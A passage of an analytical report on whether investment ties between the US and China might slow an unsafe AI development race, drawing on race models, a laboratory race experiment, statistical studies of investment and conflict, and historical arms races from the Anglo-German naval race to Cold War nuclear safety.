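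Cross-ownership, which the paper does not model, would make this trap easier to escape. If each firm owned 20 percent of the other and the two were nearly level, a firm's own progress would raise its total income at a rate of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4 instead of 2. The upper boundary would fall from 1 to 0.7, so at a hazard of 0.9 the firms could no longer get stuck in a permanent race. Above the lower boundary, both firms prefer going slowly together to racing together. Cross-ownership doesn't change that boundary, so it wouldn't help when the hazard is below it and both firms prefer to race.

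All of this assumes that the rival responds to incentives. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that aren't sure of this. Each firm decides when to stop developing for good, and the danger ends only when both have stopped. A firm is either rational or a "crazy" type that never stops, and its rival doesn't know which.

If trust is low enough, two rational firms race until disaster, because each expects that stopping would leave it behind without ending the danger. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race forever. With high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever, though a firm whose rival really is crazy can't prevent the disaster by stopping.

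In their worked example, disaster is certain only if distrust is extreme. When news of a stop takes two units of time to arrive on average, the chance that the rival is rational must be below about 9 percent. Trust counts as high once that chance is above about 17 percent. Financial decoupling might well make each government more suspicious of the other, but it would have to make them extremely suspicious for disaster to become certain.

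Ownership could also help a firm find out sooner that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster news can do harm as well as good. With faster news, a firm loses less by stopping first, because a rational rival will soon follow, but it is also more tempted to keep going until the rival has visibly stopped. When the chance that a firm is rational is about 8 percent, speeding up the news at first makes any agreement to stop impossible. Stopping becomes possible again only when news travels about four times faster than it did when agreement broke down.

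### People in a race

In the laboratory study *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han test how people behave under this sort of pressure. They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant.

In every round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. They also earned points, as follows:

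| Own choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end received 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. The prize was much larger than the other earnings, since even nine rounds of mutual Unsafe play paid only 18 points. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60 percent group who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of losing everything.

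Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and the 90 percent groups. How much risk people accepted in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices in the race either. The researchers later added the 10 percent group, which chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, a modest difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

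#### How strong is the effect of falling behind?

The result in the title comes from an exploratory analysis done after these predictions failed. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. For someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, being one step behind would raise that to 57 percent. The result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round (p = 0.113).

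It also doesn't hold generally, so the paper's title overstates the evidence. After choosing Unsafe themselves, players who were further ahead were somewhat more likely to choose it again. In a simpler analysis that averages over these situations, being ahead is associated with, if anything, slightly more Unsafe play.

The evidence is stronger on how players responded to each other. Players who had just chosen Safe had 80 to 90 percent higher odds of switching to Unsafe if their rival had chosen Unsafe than if the rival had also chosen Safe. This fits the race to the bottom that Askell and colleagues describe. But a rival's behaviour and a player's position in the race depended on earlier choices rather than random assignment, so the analysis can't establish causation.

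The rules probably also contribute to the effect of falling behind. Only a winner can suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose has no reason to choose Safe. Unsafe pays more in every round and might still win the race. A developer whose failure could cause a catastrophe would have more to lose, even if it were far behind.

*Humans Are More Diverse*, a follow-up study, tested seven AI language models on the same game and found no common response to being ahead or behind. Some models could recall the rules but miscalculated payoffs or lost track of the race. Their choices therefore provide little evidence about whether the human result would hold up.

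#### Experiments with shares in a rival

Researchers have tested shareholdings between competitors in laboratory markets. In *Anti-competitive effects of partial cross-ownership*, Hariskos, Königstein and Papadopoulos (2022) had pairs of firms choose how much to produce. Prices rose enough to concern a competition regulator when each firm's share in the other was raised from 10 to 40 percent. In *An experiment on partial cross-ownership in oligopolistic markets*, Benndorf and Odenkirchen (2021) studied firms that compete on price. Those that met the same rivals repeatedly colluded more when they held shares in each other, even though the shares gave them no control.

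These results support one part of the restraint claim, that people compete less hard when they own part of a rival and make the decisions themselves. But no published experiment seems to combine such shares with a choice about safety. The AI race game could easily be adapted to do so by giving each player 20 percent of the other's final earnings. Winning would then bring 80 points of the prize and losing 20, so the gain from winning would fall from 100 points to 60. The loser would also have a reason to care whether the winner suffered a setback.

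### Is a wider gap safer?

The laboratory result seems to conflict with the static race model, in which a wider gap makes the winner safer. In the experiment, the player who is behind takes more risks, at least after both players have been careful.

Much of the disagreement is about whose precautions matter. The model includes only the winner's, whereas the experiment records both players' choices. A wider gap could make the leader more careful and the follower less careful, in which case both results would be right. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes a similar pattern. When the firms keep to a slow pace, any firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader may pause. The follower's haste does no harm in that paper's model because only the most advanced technology creates danger.

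Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wider gap lowers the chance that the leader's system causes a disaster from 10 to 8 percent and raises the chance that the follower's system does from 10 to 13 percent. If only the winner's system can cause a disaster and the leader wins nine times out of ten, the overall risk falls from 10 to 8.5 percent. If either system can cause a disaster, the overall risk rises from 19 to 20 percent.

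If an American investment ban slowed a Chinese developer that was already behind, American companies would have more time for testing, but the Chinese company might test less to catch up. Whether the ban made the world safer would depend partly on how much damage the Chinese company's systems could do before they became the best in the world.

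## Statistical studies of investment ties and military conflict

Political scientists have spent decades using records of threats, clashes and wars to test whether commerce between countries makes conflict less likely. Most of this work covers trade because records of trade between pairs of countries are much more complete than records of investment. The fewer studies of investment offer the best statistical evidence on whether holdings in a rival country discourage a government from entering a conflict with it.

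### Why a tie might prevent a fight

The oldest argument is that fighting would destroy something valuable. *Globalization and International Conflict*, by Polachek, Seiglie and Xiang, applies this argument to direct investment. In its model, a government chooses how hostile to be towards a country where its citizens own businesses. Hostility can win concessions, but the host country responds by confiscating more of the owners' profits. If Americans earned $10 billion a year from businesses in China, and a hostile act led Beijing to take another 5 percent of it, the owners would lose $500 million a year. With half as much invested, they would lose $250 million. A government whose citizens have more invested in the other country therefore chooses less hostility. In this model, the threat of seizure restrains governments, while the leverage claim treats the same threat as a danger.

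Owners may also lobby their government for good relations. Polachek and colleagues argue that a company with a factory abroad has more reason to do so than an exporter, because the exporter can sell elsewhere but the company can't move its factory. By the same reasoning, a fund that can sell its foreign shares quickly has less reason to lobby. Not all business owners want peace. Schneider (2023), in *Economics and Conflict*, describes earlier work with Schulze in which exporters tolerate a military adventure until its costs exceed what they gain from the freer trade it brings.

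Another possibility is that conquest is no longer profitable. Norman Angell made this argument in 1909, and it seems stronger for an economy based on skills and mobile capital than for one based on mining. But the profit from conquest depends much more on what a country's wealth consists of than on who owns the shares, so a ban on foreign investment would hardly affect it.

The last mechanism is costly signalling, in which a leader shows resolve by accepting market losses. Governments in a crisis have reason to bluff, so their threats are hard to believe. *Investing in the Peace* (Gartzke, Li and Boehmer, 2001) points out that political trouble makes investors pull out or demand higher returns. A leader who keeps up a threat despite these losses must care a good deal about the issue, so the rival can offer better terms without either side having to fight.

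Gartzke and colleagues give the example of the Agadir crisis of 1911, when France sent troops to Morocco and Germany demanded compensation. France and Britain withdrew funds from German banks, a financial crisis followed in September, and Germany accepted French control of Morocco in November. The researchers interpret the withdrawals as a signal of resolve. But the withdrawals also did a lot of damage to Germany, so it's hard to tell whether Germany gave way because it had learned how resolved its opponents were or because of the financial damage.

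### The dispute over costs

Gartzke and colleagues prefer the signalling explanation because they think the argument from cost ignores that a rival can demand more from a state with more to lose from war.

Suppose two states are in a dispute over $100 and each has an even chance of winning a war. War would cost the first state $20 and the second between nothing and $40, with every value equally likely. Only the second state knows its exact cost. The first state makes one offer, and if the second rejects it, they fight.

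In an example from Gartzke and colleagues, one state offers another $30. The second accepts if war would cost it at least $20, which is true half the time, and otherwise they fight. If each state also gets $10 from economic ties that a war would destroy, the first cuts its offer to $20, because the second also keeps its $10 by accepting. The ties change the terms of the settlement, but the states still fight half the time.

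Gartzke and colleagues allow an exception when a state would lose more from war than it could hope to gain. Such a state gives in to any demand. They expect economic ties to have this effect only in minor disputes.

Polachek and Xiang (2008), in *How Opportunity Costs Decrease the Probability of War*, found that this argument is mistaken because $30 isn't the first state's best offer. If it offers $30, it keeps $70 half the time and otherwise gets a war worth $30, for an average of $50. If it offers $40, it keeps $60 three quarters of the time and otherwise gets the war, for an average of $52.50. So without the ties, it offers $40 and the chance of war is 25 percent. With the ties, the best offer is still $40, but the second state always accepts it, so the chance of war is zero. Gartzke and colleagues had overlooked that the first state also wants to keep its own $10, which makes it less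 willing to risk a low offer.

The result changes if only the second state benefits from the ties. The first state then offers $35, and the chance of war is 12.5 percent. Cutting the ties would double that chance but get the second state $5 more in any settlement. The restraint claim and the leverage claim are both right in this case, and a government might reasonably cut the ties even though that would make war more likely.

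The correction restores the argument from cost but doesn't refute signalling. Polachek and Xiang note that signalling also works only when a government has something to lose, since giving up a worthless tie proves nothing. Both mechanisms therefore weaken as two economies separate. Schneider reports a 2019 finding by Spaniel and Malone that the argument from cost works when a state is unsure how much war would cost its rival, but not when it is unsure how much the prize is worth. In a contest over AI, the two governments may be most uncertain about the value of the prize.

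### What the data on investment show

Gartzke and colleagues tested their account on pairs of countries that were neighbours or included a major power, from 1951 to 1985. For each pair, they recorded whether a militarized dispute began in each year, meaning that one state threatened, displayed or used force against the other. Their largest sample has 20,990 observations, each covering one pair in one year, and a dispute began in 622 of them, or about 3 percent.

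The study measured financial openness by counting how many of eight kinds of restriction on payments and currency each government imposed. It measured investment as each country's total inward and outward direct investment relative to the size of its economy. For each pair, it used the lower of the two countries' figures, assuming that the less open country limits the relationship. The table gives the study's estimates for two neighbouring states without an alliance.

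| Situation | Chance that a dispute begins in a given year |
| --- | --- |
| Average pair | 1.05% |
| Both in the same currency area | 0.54% |
| Openness and direct investment each one standard deviation higher | 0.28% |
| Both of the above, with trade also one standard deviation higher | 0.13% |

Over ten years, the increase in openness and investment would lower the chance of at least one dispute from about 10 percent to about 3 percent. The effect is large but comes from only 2,133 observations, because data on investment were missing for most of the sample. Gartzke and colleagues advise caution about results from samples this small. The estimate for currency areas isn't statistically significant in this sample, so the second and fourth rows deserve less weight. The evidence for openness is firmer because its estimate remains significant in an analysis of 9,303 observations that leaves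 out the investment measure.

A more basic problem with using these figures for the United States and China is that a country's total direct investment doesn't show where the money went. Polachek and colleagues illustrate this with American investment of $30 billion in England and almost none in Cuba. A measure based on the American total has the same value for both relationships, so it can't show whether the United States gets on better with the countries it invests in.

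Polachek and colleagues therefore collected data on direct investment between pairs of countries. The data cover 53 countries from 1990 to 2000, and at least one country in each pair belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. There were too few militarized disputes in that decade to study, so they used news reports, from which a computer had extracted about 450,000 events between countries. They weighted each event by its severity and subtracted cooperation from conflict to get net conflict.

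They found that 10 percent more direct investment went with 3.3 percent less net conflict, and 10 percent more trade with 7.7 percent less. The average pair of countries already cooperated more than it quarrelled, so the investment result means a little more cooperation on balance, and not necessarily fewer threats of force. They measured only each year's new investment, so a factory built in 1992 counts in 1992 but not afterwards, although its owners still have just as much to lose. Investment bans often stop new purchases but leave in place old holdings, which this measure omits.

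A 1986 study by Mark Gasiorowski compared countries' capital flows in 1960–64 with conflict between 1960 and 1977. Later researchers disagree about what he found. Polachek and colleagues say he found a weak link between more direct investment and more conflict, and Gartzke and colleagues say he found that short-term capital flows increased conflict while trade reduced it. But Polachek and Xiang list the study among those in which investment promotes peace. It seems safest not to count the study as evidence for either side.

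There is very little evidence about portfolio investment. Gartzke and colleagues left it out because the data were too limited. Polachek and colleagues had no figures for portfolio investment between pairs of countries, but they suspect that governments would do less to protect short-term investments than factories. If the ties between American and Chinese AI companies consist mostly of small shareholdings, even the favourable results may not apply to them.

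### Investors avoid hostile countries

Companies don't like to build factories where a war may start. Peace could therefore cause investment instead of the other way round, and hostility between two governments could both reduce investment and increase disputes. Gartzke and colleagues tried to address this by comparing disputes in one year with investment in the year before. That helps only if investors are slow to notice trouble, because a company that expects a crisis in three years will stay away now.

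Polachek and colleagues jointly estimated how investment affects conflict and how conflict affects investment. They found that 10 percent less net conflict went with 9.8 percent more investment, about three times the percentage effect of investment on conflict. So a good part of the raw association between investment and peace probably arises because investors are wary of conflict.

To isolate the effect of investment on conflict, the study uses factors such as telephone lines and school enrolment, on the assumption that these change investment without directly changing conflict. To isolate the reverse effect, it uses factors such as whether two countries share a border, on the assumption that these change conflict but not investment. The second assumption is hard to believe, because companies often invest in neighbouring countries for ordinary commercial reasons. The first is more plausible,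 but richer and better educated countries may also cooperate more regardless of how much others invest in them.

A more serious weakness for the question of decoupling is that both studies mostly compare different pairs of countries. France and Germany invest more in each other than India and Pakistan do, and quarrel less, but the pairs differ in many other ways. To learn what happens when two countries cut their ties, it would be better to follow the same pair before and after. Polachek and colleagues didn't do this because their data covered only 11 years and had many gaps. Gartzke and colleagues tried a version of it, found the results discouraging and rejected the method, partly because it absorbs much of the limited variation in disputes. Their objection is reasonable, since disputes are rare and most pairs never have one, but the studies therefore provide little evidence about the effect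 of a change within one relationship.

Similar interests could lead countries both to invest in each other and to avoid disputes, but researchers can account for this shared cause by measuring those interests. Gartzke and colleagues added a measure of how similarly two states voted in the United Nations General Assembly. Direct investment still had a significant effect, while the evidence for openness became weaker. However, voting records are a crude guide to whether two governments expect to become rivals, and that expectation would drive both investment bans and an AI race.

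### Open markets, democracy or contracts?

In 2007 Gartzke made a broader argument, usually known as the capitalist peace. He argued that economic development and open markets explain why democracies rarely fight each other (the democratic peace). Democracy no longer had a significant effect once he included these factors in his analysis of militarized disputes from 1950 to 1992.

Dafoe (2011), in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace*, traced this result to three choices in the research design. The sample left out certain communist countries and all years before 1966. The analysis added controls for regions, and it handled changes over time incorrectly. Dafoe concluded that the democratic peace remains one of the most robust findings in the field. *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* examined how strongly another factor would have to be linked to both democracy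 and peace to explain the connection between them. Financial openness was linked strongly enough to both only for disputes in the 1980s.

Most of this debate doesn't matter for the United States and China, because they aren't both democracies, and openness could reduce disputes between them even if it had nothing to do with the democratic peace. The missing communist countries are more of a concern, because a study that leaves out many communist states is a poor guide to relations with one. Gartzke and colleagues' 2001 study had a related problem, as its data on openness also began in 1966. To check whether gaps in the data could have produced their results, they filled them in with high values and then with low ones, and the main findings stayed largely the same. That is reassuring about the gaps, but filled-in values can't supply the variety that more communist countries would have added.

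Mousseau, Orsun and colleagues (2013), in *Capitalism and Peace*, argue that studies should measure whether ordinary people make their living through contracts with strangers, rather than how open markets are. People who live by such contracts depend on courts to enforce them, and they benefit when others in the market, at home or abroad, are well off. People who depend on family, clan or political patrons have less reason to care about strangers. Mousseau and colleagues use life insurance to measure reliance on contracts, because a policy pays out after the customer is dead. The customer can't punish a company that breaks its promise, and so has to trust the legal system.

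They compared most pairs of countries from 1961 to 2001 and counted international crises, in which policymakers perceive a threat. After they accounted for contracts, neither democracy nor free markets had a significant effect. If they are right, an American ban on investment in Chinese AI would do little direct harm to peace, because people in both countries would still do business with strangers at home. It would also mean that financial openness looked important in earlier studies only because countries with many contracts also tend to have open markets.

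Defenders of the democratic peace dispute this. Dafoe objected that contracts and democracy overlap only moderately, and calculated that under a strict definition of democracy there were no deadly disputes between democracies either. Bruce Russett suggested that democracy might regain its effect if Mousseau controlled for differences between political systems. Mousseau and colleagues added that control and used a graded measure of contracts instead of a binary one, and their result held. Dafoe, Oneal and Russett then re-analysed Mousseau's work, and according to the summary *Democratic Peace Holds After Correcting Data and Imputation Errors*, the effect of democracy survived. Neither side tested whether a particular cross-border shareholding affects the risk of conflict.

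### When ties make conflict more likely

Barbieri (1996) challenged the commercial peace more directly in *Economic Interdependence*. She measured how important each trading relationship was to the countries in it and found that trade increased conflict. Gartzke and colleagues suspect that her measure produced the result. John Oneal and Bruce Russett found this effect only among pairs of countries that were not neighbours and did not include a major power. If they are right, Barbieri's finding doesn't apply to the United States and China, though it would still be a reason not to assume that all economic ties promote peace.

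There are good reasons to expect some economic ties to cause conflict. Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that unequal trade gives the less dependent country power over the other. Gartzke and colleagues found more disputes between countries when one had pegged its currency to the other's, which made it dependent on the other's policies. They think old colonial ties may explain this. But Harrison Wagner, whose objection Schneider describes, showed that unequal dependence doesn't automatically become a bargaining advantage. It's also unclear why the less dependent country would start a fight when it could threaten to cut economic ties instead.

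Ties with third countries may also matter. According to Schneider, Martin and colleagues found in 2008 that trade between two countries makes conflict between them less likely, while extensive trade with others makes it more likely, because a country with many partners loses less when it falls out with one. A later re-examination showed that the second finding depends heavily on how researchers set up the analysis. If the second finding is correct, replacing a Chinese AI company's American investors with Gulf ones would give Beijing less reason to worry about American reactions, even if total foreign investment stayed the same.

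### Expecting to lose the tie

In 1996, the political scientist Dale Copeland first published a theory of why economic ties sometimes calm a rivalry and sometimes inflame it. His trade expectations theory holds that a government cares more about the trade it expects in future than the trade it has now. Dependence on a partner promotes peace if the government expects the partner to keep trading. If the government expects to be cut off, the same dependence gives it a reason to act before its position weakens. Copeland's best-known case is Japan in 1941, which depended on American oil and went to war after losing access to it.

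The more a country depends on an economic tie, the more it can gain from good relations while it trusts its partner, and the more it has to fear once that trust is gone. Suppose, for example, a tie is worth 10 to a country if it lasts, but losing it would cost 15 because the country has built its industry around it. If the chance that the tie lasts is 90 percent, it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 15 = 7.5. If the chance falls to 30 percent, it is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 15 = −7.5. For a country with a fifth as much at stake, the values are 1.5 and −1.5.

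On the simple argument from cost, the danger rises steadily as ties shrink and is greatest when they are gone. On Copeland's view, it is greatest during the separation, when a country still depends on ties that it expects to lose, and it may fall again once the country has found substitutes. An announcement can also do harm before any investor sells. The US Treasury's October proposal to cover developers of any AI system could lower Chinese expectations of future ties in this way, and Beijing's draft export controls could lower American expectations.

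Copeland's theory is about trade in goods such as oil and food, which are hard to replace. Money is easier to replace, since a Chinese developer that loses an American investor may find a domestic one. The theory therefore seems to fit advanced chips better than shareholdings. A developer that expected to lose its supply of chips might rush to train its next model before then and cut testing to do so.

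The statistical studies can't settle whether Copeland is right, because they measure how much investment countries had, not how much they expected to have. Expectations are hard to observe, and Copeland's own evidence comes mostly from historical cases, including the First World War. It is also hard to tell whether expectations cause conflict. A government usually expects to lose access because relations are already bad, and bad relations could lead to war or racing on their own.

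### Disputes are not races

Even a perfect study of investment and military disputes would miss much of what unsafe racing involves. Gartzke and colleagues' data would not record a dispute if a Chinese company cut its safety testing from two months to one, or if Washington doubled its spending on military AI without threatening anyone. The news reports that Polachek and colleagues used cover a wider range of behaviour, but they record what one country did to another, so they would not count a company skipping a safety test.

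States that have fewer disputes do not necessarily arm less. Schneider describes a 2018 model by James Fearon in which trade affects military spending in two opposite ways. Trade makes peace more valuable, which gives states less reason to arm. It also makes them richer, so each has more to gain by seizing what the other owns. Investment could have similarly opposing effects in an AI race if it made the leading developer both a more profitable partner and a more attractive target for theft.

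Investment ties might still make racing safer indirectly by making war seem less likely. In the earlier two-team race, commercial losses accounted for 30 percent of enmity and fear for security accounted for the rest. If investment reduced that fear by a quarter, enmity would fall from 1 to 0.825. With a maximum ability of 0.5, the risk of disaster would fall from 83.3 to 79.8 percent. That is a bigger improvement than a pair of 20 percent shareholdings would bring through dividends alone. But this calculation assumes that fewer military disputes lead to less fear of a rival's AI, which none of these studies tested.

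Even if investment ties reduce the danger of war between the United States and China, they might leave the race to build the best AI just as intense, or intensify it. Gartzke and colleagues cite earlier work by Gartzke and Dong-Joon Jo, who found that pairs of liberal states had fewer militarized conflicts but more non-military ones. Signalling would help to explain this, because economic ties give governments non-military ways to compete, such as racing to build better AI.

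## Historical arms races with and without financial ties

Histories of particular arms races show how fast rivals built weapons and how carefully they handled them, which statistics on military disputes leave out. Britain and Germany competed to build battleships before 1914 while their banks, insurers and merchants did extensive business with each other. After 1945, the United States and the Soviet Union competed to build nuclear weapons while investing almost nothing in each other's economies.

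### Battleships between trading partners

Gartzke and Lupu calculate in *Trading on Preconceptions* (2012) that Germany accounted for about 10 percent of Britain's foreign trade in 1913, and Britain for about 12 percent of Germany's. London's merchant banks guaranteed trade debts owed by firms on the Continent, and Ferguson describes in *Earning from History?* (2008) how these banks came under threat when the foreign firms stopped paying in July 1914. Lloyd's of London insured much of Germany's merchant fleet. Before the war, its underwriters told a British government inquiry that they would compensate German owners for ships that the Royal Navy captured or sank.

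Arms makers also had financial ties across the two countries. From 1886 a London company, the Nobel Dynamite Trust, owned explosives factories in both Britain and Germany. British battleships carried armour made by a process that the German firm Krupp developed and licensed abroad. Owners like these had little reason to want a slower race, because they earned more when both sides bought more ships and shells. An investor in a chipmaker that supplied both American and Chinese AI developers would have a similar incentive.

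Germany's navy laws of 1898 and 1900 aimed for two large warships to every three British ones, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the plan, expected such a fleet to make Britain accept Germany as an equal world power. In 1906 the Royal Navy launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made older ones obsolete, and Germany adopted the new type, planning three large ships a year. In 1908 it raised the rate to four a year for the next four years. Britain responded in 1909 with eight of its own. When war began, Britain had 45 of the new ships in service or under construction and Germany had 26, four fewer than Tirpitz's ratio required.

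#### What financiers asked for

Some of the pressure to build faster came from the City of London, Britain's financial district. At a City meeting in 1909, Lord Rothschild, whose family ran banks in several European capitals, proposed a resolution that called for a huge increase in spending and promised the City's financial support. David Lloyd George, the British finance minister, gave this account in a speech reported in Papers Past's *The Liberal Policy*. A second Papers Past report dates the meeting to 1 April and gives the purpose of the spending as national defence. Lloyd George was attacking Rothschild for then opposing the taxes needed to fund the spending, so he had a motive to make Rothschild look inconsistent.

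The eight ships cost £16 million at the prices Lloyd George gave in his *Limehouse speech* (Beers and Politics). His budget statement (Hansard, 1909) said that every two ships would add nearly a penny a year to the income tax during the two years of construction, so eight would add nearly four pence. By Lloyd George's account, Rothschild complained about this cost but still wanted the ships.

Other businessmen did try to slow the race. The banker Ernest Cassel and the German shipping magnate Albert Ballin helped arrange for Richard Haldane, the British war minister, to visit Berlin for talks in February 1912. According to 1914-1918-online, the talks never had a chance of success because Tirpitz could block any agreement and Britain wanted to keep a clear lead while spending less.

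Domestic tax problems probably limited German naval building more than foreign creditors did. The German government found it increasingly hard to raise money for the ships, and critics argued that it should give priority to the army. Britain introduced new taxes and kept building. This limit didn't depend on financial ties, because a government can run short of tax revenue whether or not foreigners own assets in the country.

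The Agadir crisis of 1911 is the most plausible case of foreign money changing German policy. Gartzke and Lupu cite the historian L.C.F. Turner, who gives three reasons why Germany backed down: French lenders withdrew their loans and German financiers then called for calm; the German navy was weak; and neither Austria-Hungary nor Russia had much interest in Morocco. But the defeat gave Tirpitz an argument for a stronger navy, and Germany passed another navy law in 1912. The financial pressure may have helped to prevent a war without stopping Germany's naval buildup.

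The naval race provides less evidence about care than about speed. A hastily built battleship mainly endangers its own crew, so its owner already has good reason to test it. Even so, British battlecruiser crews later took risks to fire faster, such as keeping extra propellant near the guns and leaving protective doors open. Many historians think this helps explain why three of the ships exploded at the Battle of Jutland in 1916, killing more than 3,000 men. By then the war had cut most financial ties, so the episode can't show whether those ties would have encouraged more caution.

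### Angell and the lessons of 1914

World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* points out that Norman Angell considered war irrational. Ferguson instead describes him as arguing that war between the great powers had become economically impossible. Many observers also think the outbreak of war in 1914 refuted Angell. Defense Priorities' *So long to the capitalist peace* (2022) repeats this reading, saying 1914 confirmed that states care more about power and security than about wealth.

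*The Great Illusion* (Angell, 1910) traced the arms race to a widespread assumption that a growing nation needs territory and political force to prosper. On this account, financial ties make conquest unprofitable, but they slow a race only if leaders realize this and change course. The British and German building programmes are consistent with this view, but so is almost any race, since one can always say that the leaders misunderstood their interests.

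Gartzke and Lupu defend the commercial peace by comparing the crises of 1871 to 1914. Britain and France nearly fought over Siam in 1893 and over Fashoda in East Africa in 1898, but each time one side gave way. In 1904 the Russian navy fired on British fishing boats by mistake, and Britain chose not to retaliate even though its ally Japan was at war with Russia. Germany backed down over Morocco in 1905 and again in 1911. In the Balkans, where states traded much less with one another, crises led to wars in 1876, 1885, 1897, 1912 and 1913.

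The fighting in 1914 began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, whose trade had collapsed after a tariff dispute in 1906. Germany and Russia then spread the war, Germany by supporting Austria-Hungary and Russia by supporting Serbia. Gartzke and Lupu suggest that economic ties contributed to this, because Germany and Russia had so much to lose from fighting each other that their threats were hard to believe. To seem more determined, each committed itself more firmly to an ally with less to lose, and each expected the other to back down as it had before.

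The trade figures in their own study make this defence less convincing:

| Pair of countries | Share of the first country's trade | Share of the second country's trade | Relationship in August 1914 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany and Russia | 13.5% | 45.5% | At war |
| Britain and Germany | 10.0% | 11.8% | At war |
| France and Germany | 11.7% | 7.0% | At war |
| Germany and Austria-Hungary | 9.3% | 37.0% | Same side |
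| Britain and France | 7.1% | 14.1% | Same side |
| Austria-Hungary and Russia | 4.2% | 3.5% | At war |

Germany and Russia traded more with each other than any other pair in the data, yet Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August 1914. Britain and Germany traded the second most and were at war three days later. The weak ties between Austria-Hungary and Serbia may explain where the fighting started, but not why strong ties failed to keep the other countries out.

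Gartzke and Lupu acknowledge that they can't prove that economic ties worked. They argue that one war shows only that ties aren't sufficient for peace, and that people who study a case because it ended in war overlook the crises that ended quietly. This is a fair reply to those who treat 1914 as a refutation, but it doesn't help much with arms races, because Britain and Germany competed in shipbuilding during the same years when, by their account, economic ties were keeping the peace between the two countries.

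### Bankers' fear of war

Kirshner (2008) argues in *Appeasing Bankers* that bankers dread war because it threatens economic stability. His cases range from the Spanish-American War to the 1982 Falklands crisis. In his account of the latter, British bankers failed to support Margaret Thatcher even though she was their political ally. If financiers reliably prefer peace, cross-border investment might give them more reason to press for it.

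Investors and bankers can only press for peace if they see the danger coming. Ferguson shows that the crises over Morocco and the Balkans in the decade before 1914 hardly affected the London bond market. The yield on German government bonds, which rises when investors get nervous, rose only from 3.90 percent on 5 June 1914 to 3.95 percent on 24 July, eight days before Germany declared war on Russia. Lord Rothschild expected the trouble in the Balkans to blow over, according to Standpoint's *Insider War Trading* (2014). Once the panic began, *The Economist* hoped for a declaration of neutrality, and the governor of the Bank of England pleaded with Lloyd George to keep Britain out of the war, but Britain entered it on 4 August.

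Investors noticed the danger much sooner in the 1930s. German bonds fell in London almost as soon as Hitler took office in 1933. Several London banks, including Schröders and Kleinworts, held German debts on which Germany was paying interest but not principal. A war would have forced them to write off these debts, and Ferguson thinks this self-interest was one reason the City supported appeasing Hitler. Not every banker agreed, and *The Economist* objected that concessions made Germany stronger.

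The financial stake between Britain and Germany encouraged restraint only in Britain. British creditors stood to lose their money in a war, while Germany, as the debtor, could stop paying. Budget worries also slowed British rearmament while Germany was rearming quickly. For financial ties to slow both countries, German investors would have needed a lot to lose in Britain and enough influence over Hitler for that to matter.

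Financiers can also lose the policy debate at home. Kirshner devotes a chapter to interwar Japan, where the military defeated financial interests. In 1936 army officers murdered the finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, who had tried to hold down military spending.

Even an influential banker who fears war may want a faster race. Rothschild could want both peace and more dreadnoughts if he thought a strong navy would deter Germany. Likewise, an investor who dreaded a war between the United States and China might want American AI companies to move as fast as possible.

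### Nuclear weapons without shared investors

The Bolshevik government stopped paying Russia's foreign debts in February 1918, and by the 1930s the bonds were almost worthless, according to Ferguson. The Soviet state owned its weapons laboratories and factories, so Americans couldn't buy shares in them. Neither country's investors could therefore expect a share of the gains if the other side won the nuclear competition.

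For most of the first two decades, the two sides built with little restraint. The American stockpile grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960. Financial caution at home contributed to this growth. Kirshner titles his chapter on the early Cold War "National security rests on the dollar". President Eisenhower wanted to limit military spending, and he relied more on nuclear weapons partly because they cost less than large armies.

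#### Corners cut

Both countries took serious risks to keep up. In October 1960 the Soviet commander Mitrofan Nedelin was under pressure to test a new long-range missile, and engineers worked on it at the launch pad while it was fueled. The missile exploded, killing Nedelin and dozens of others. The next year a reactor on the new Soviet submarine K-19 lost its coolant at sea. The submarine had no backup cooling system, and several sailors died of radiation sickness after improvising one.

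The United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack couldn't destroy them all. One broke up over North Carolina in January 1961, and a government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of its bombs from exploding. Crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered plutonium before the United States ended these flights.

#### Safety measures that each side wanted for itself

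In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Members of Congress had visited bases there and found lightly guarded bombs on allied aircraft, and officials worried that someone might use one without permission. Some commanders feared that the locks would delay their response to an attack. The US Navy kept such locks off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War.

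The United States also set a safety standard for warhead accidents in 1968. If the conventional explosive in a warhead went off at any one point, the chance of a nuclear explosion larger than four pounds of TNT had to be below one in a million. The Soviet Union initially stored its warheads apart from its missiles and aircraft, under separate guard.

Each of these measures benefited the country that adopted it even if its rival did nothing. A government doesn't need a stake in its rival's success to want its own weapons to stay locked and not explode by accident. But the measures also reduced readiness, which explains why governments adopted them slowly and unevenly.

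#### Agreements between the two sides

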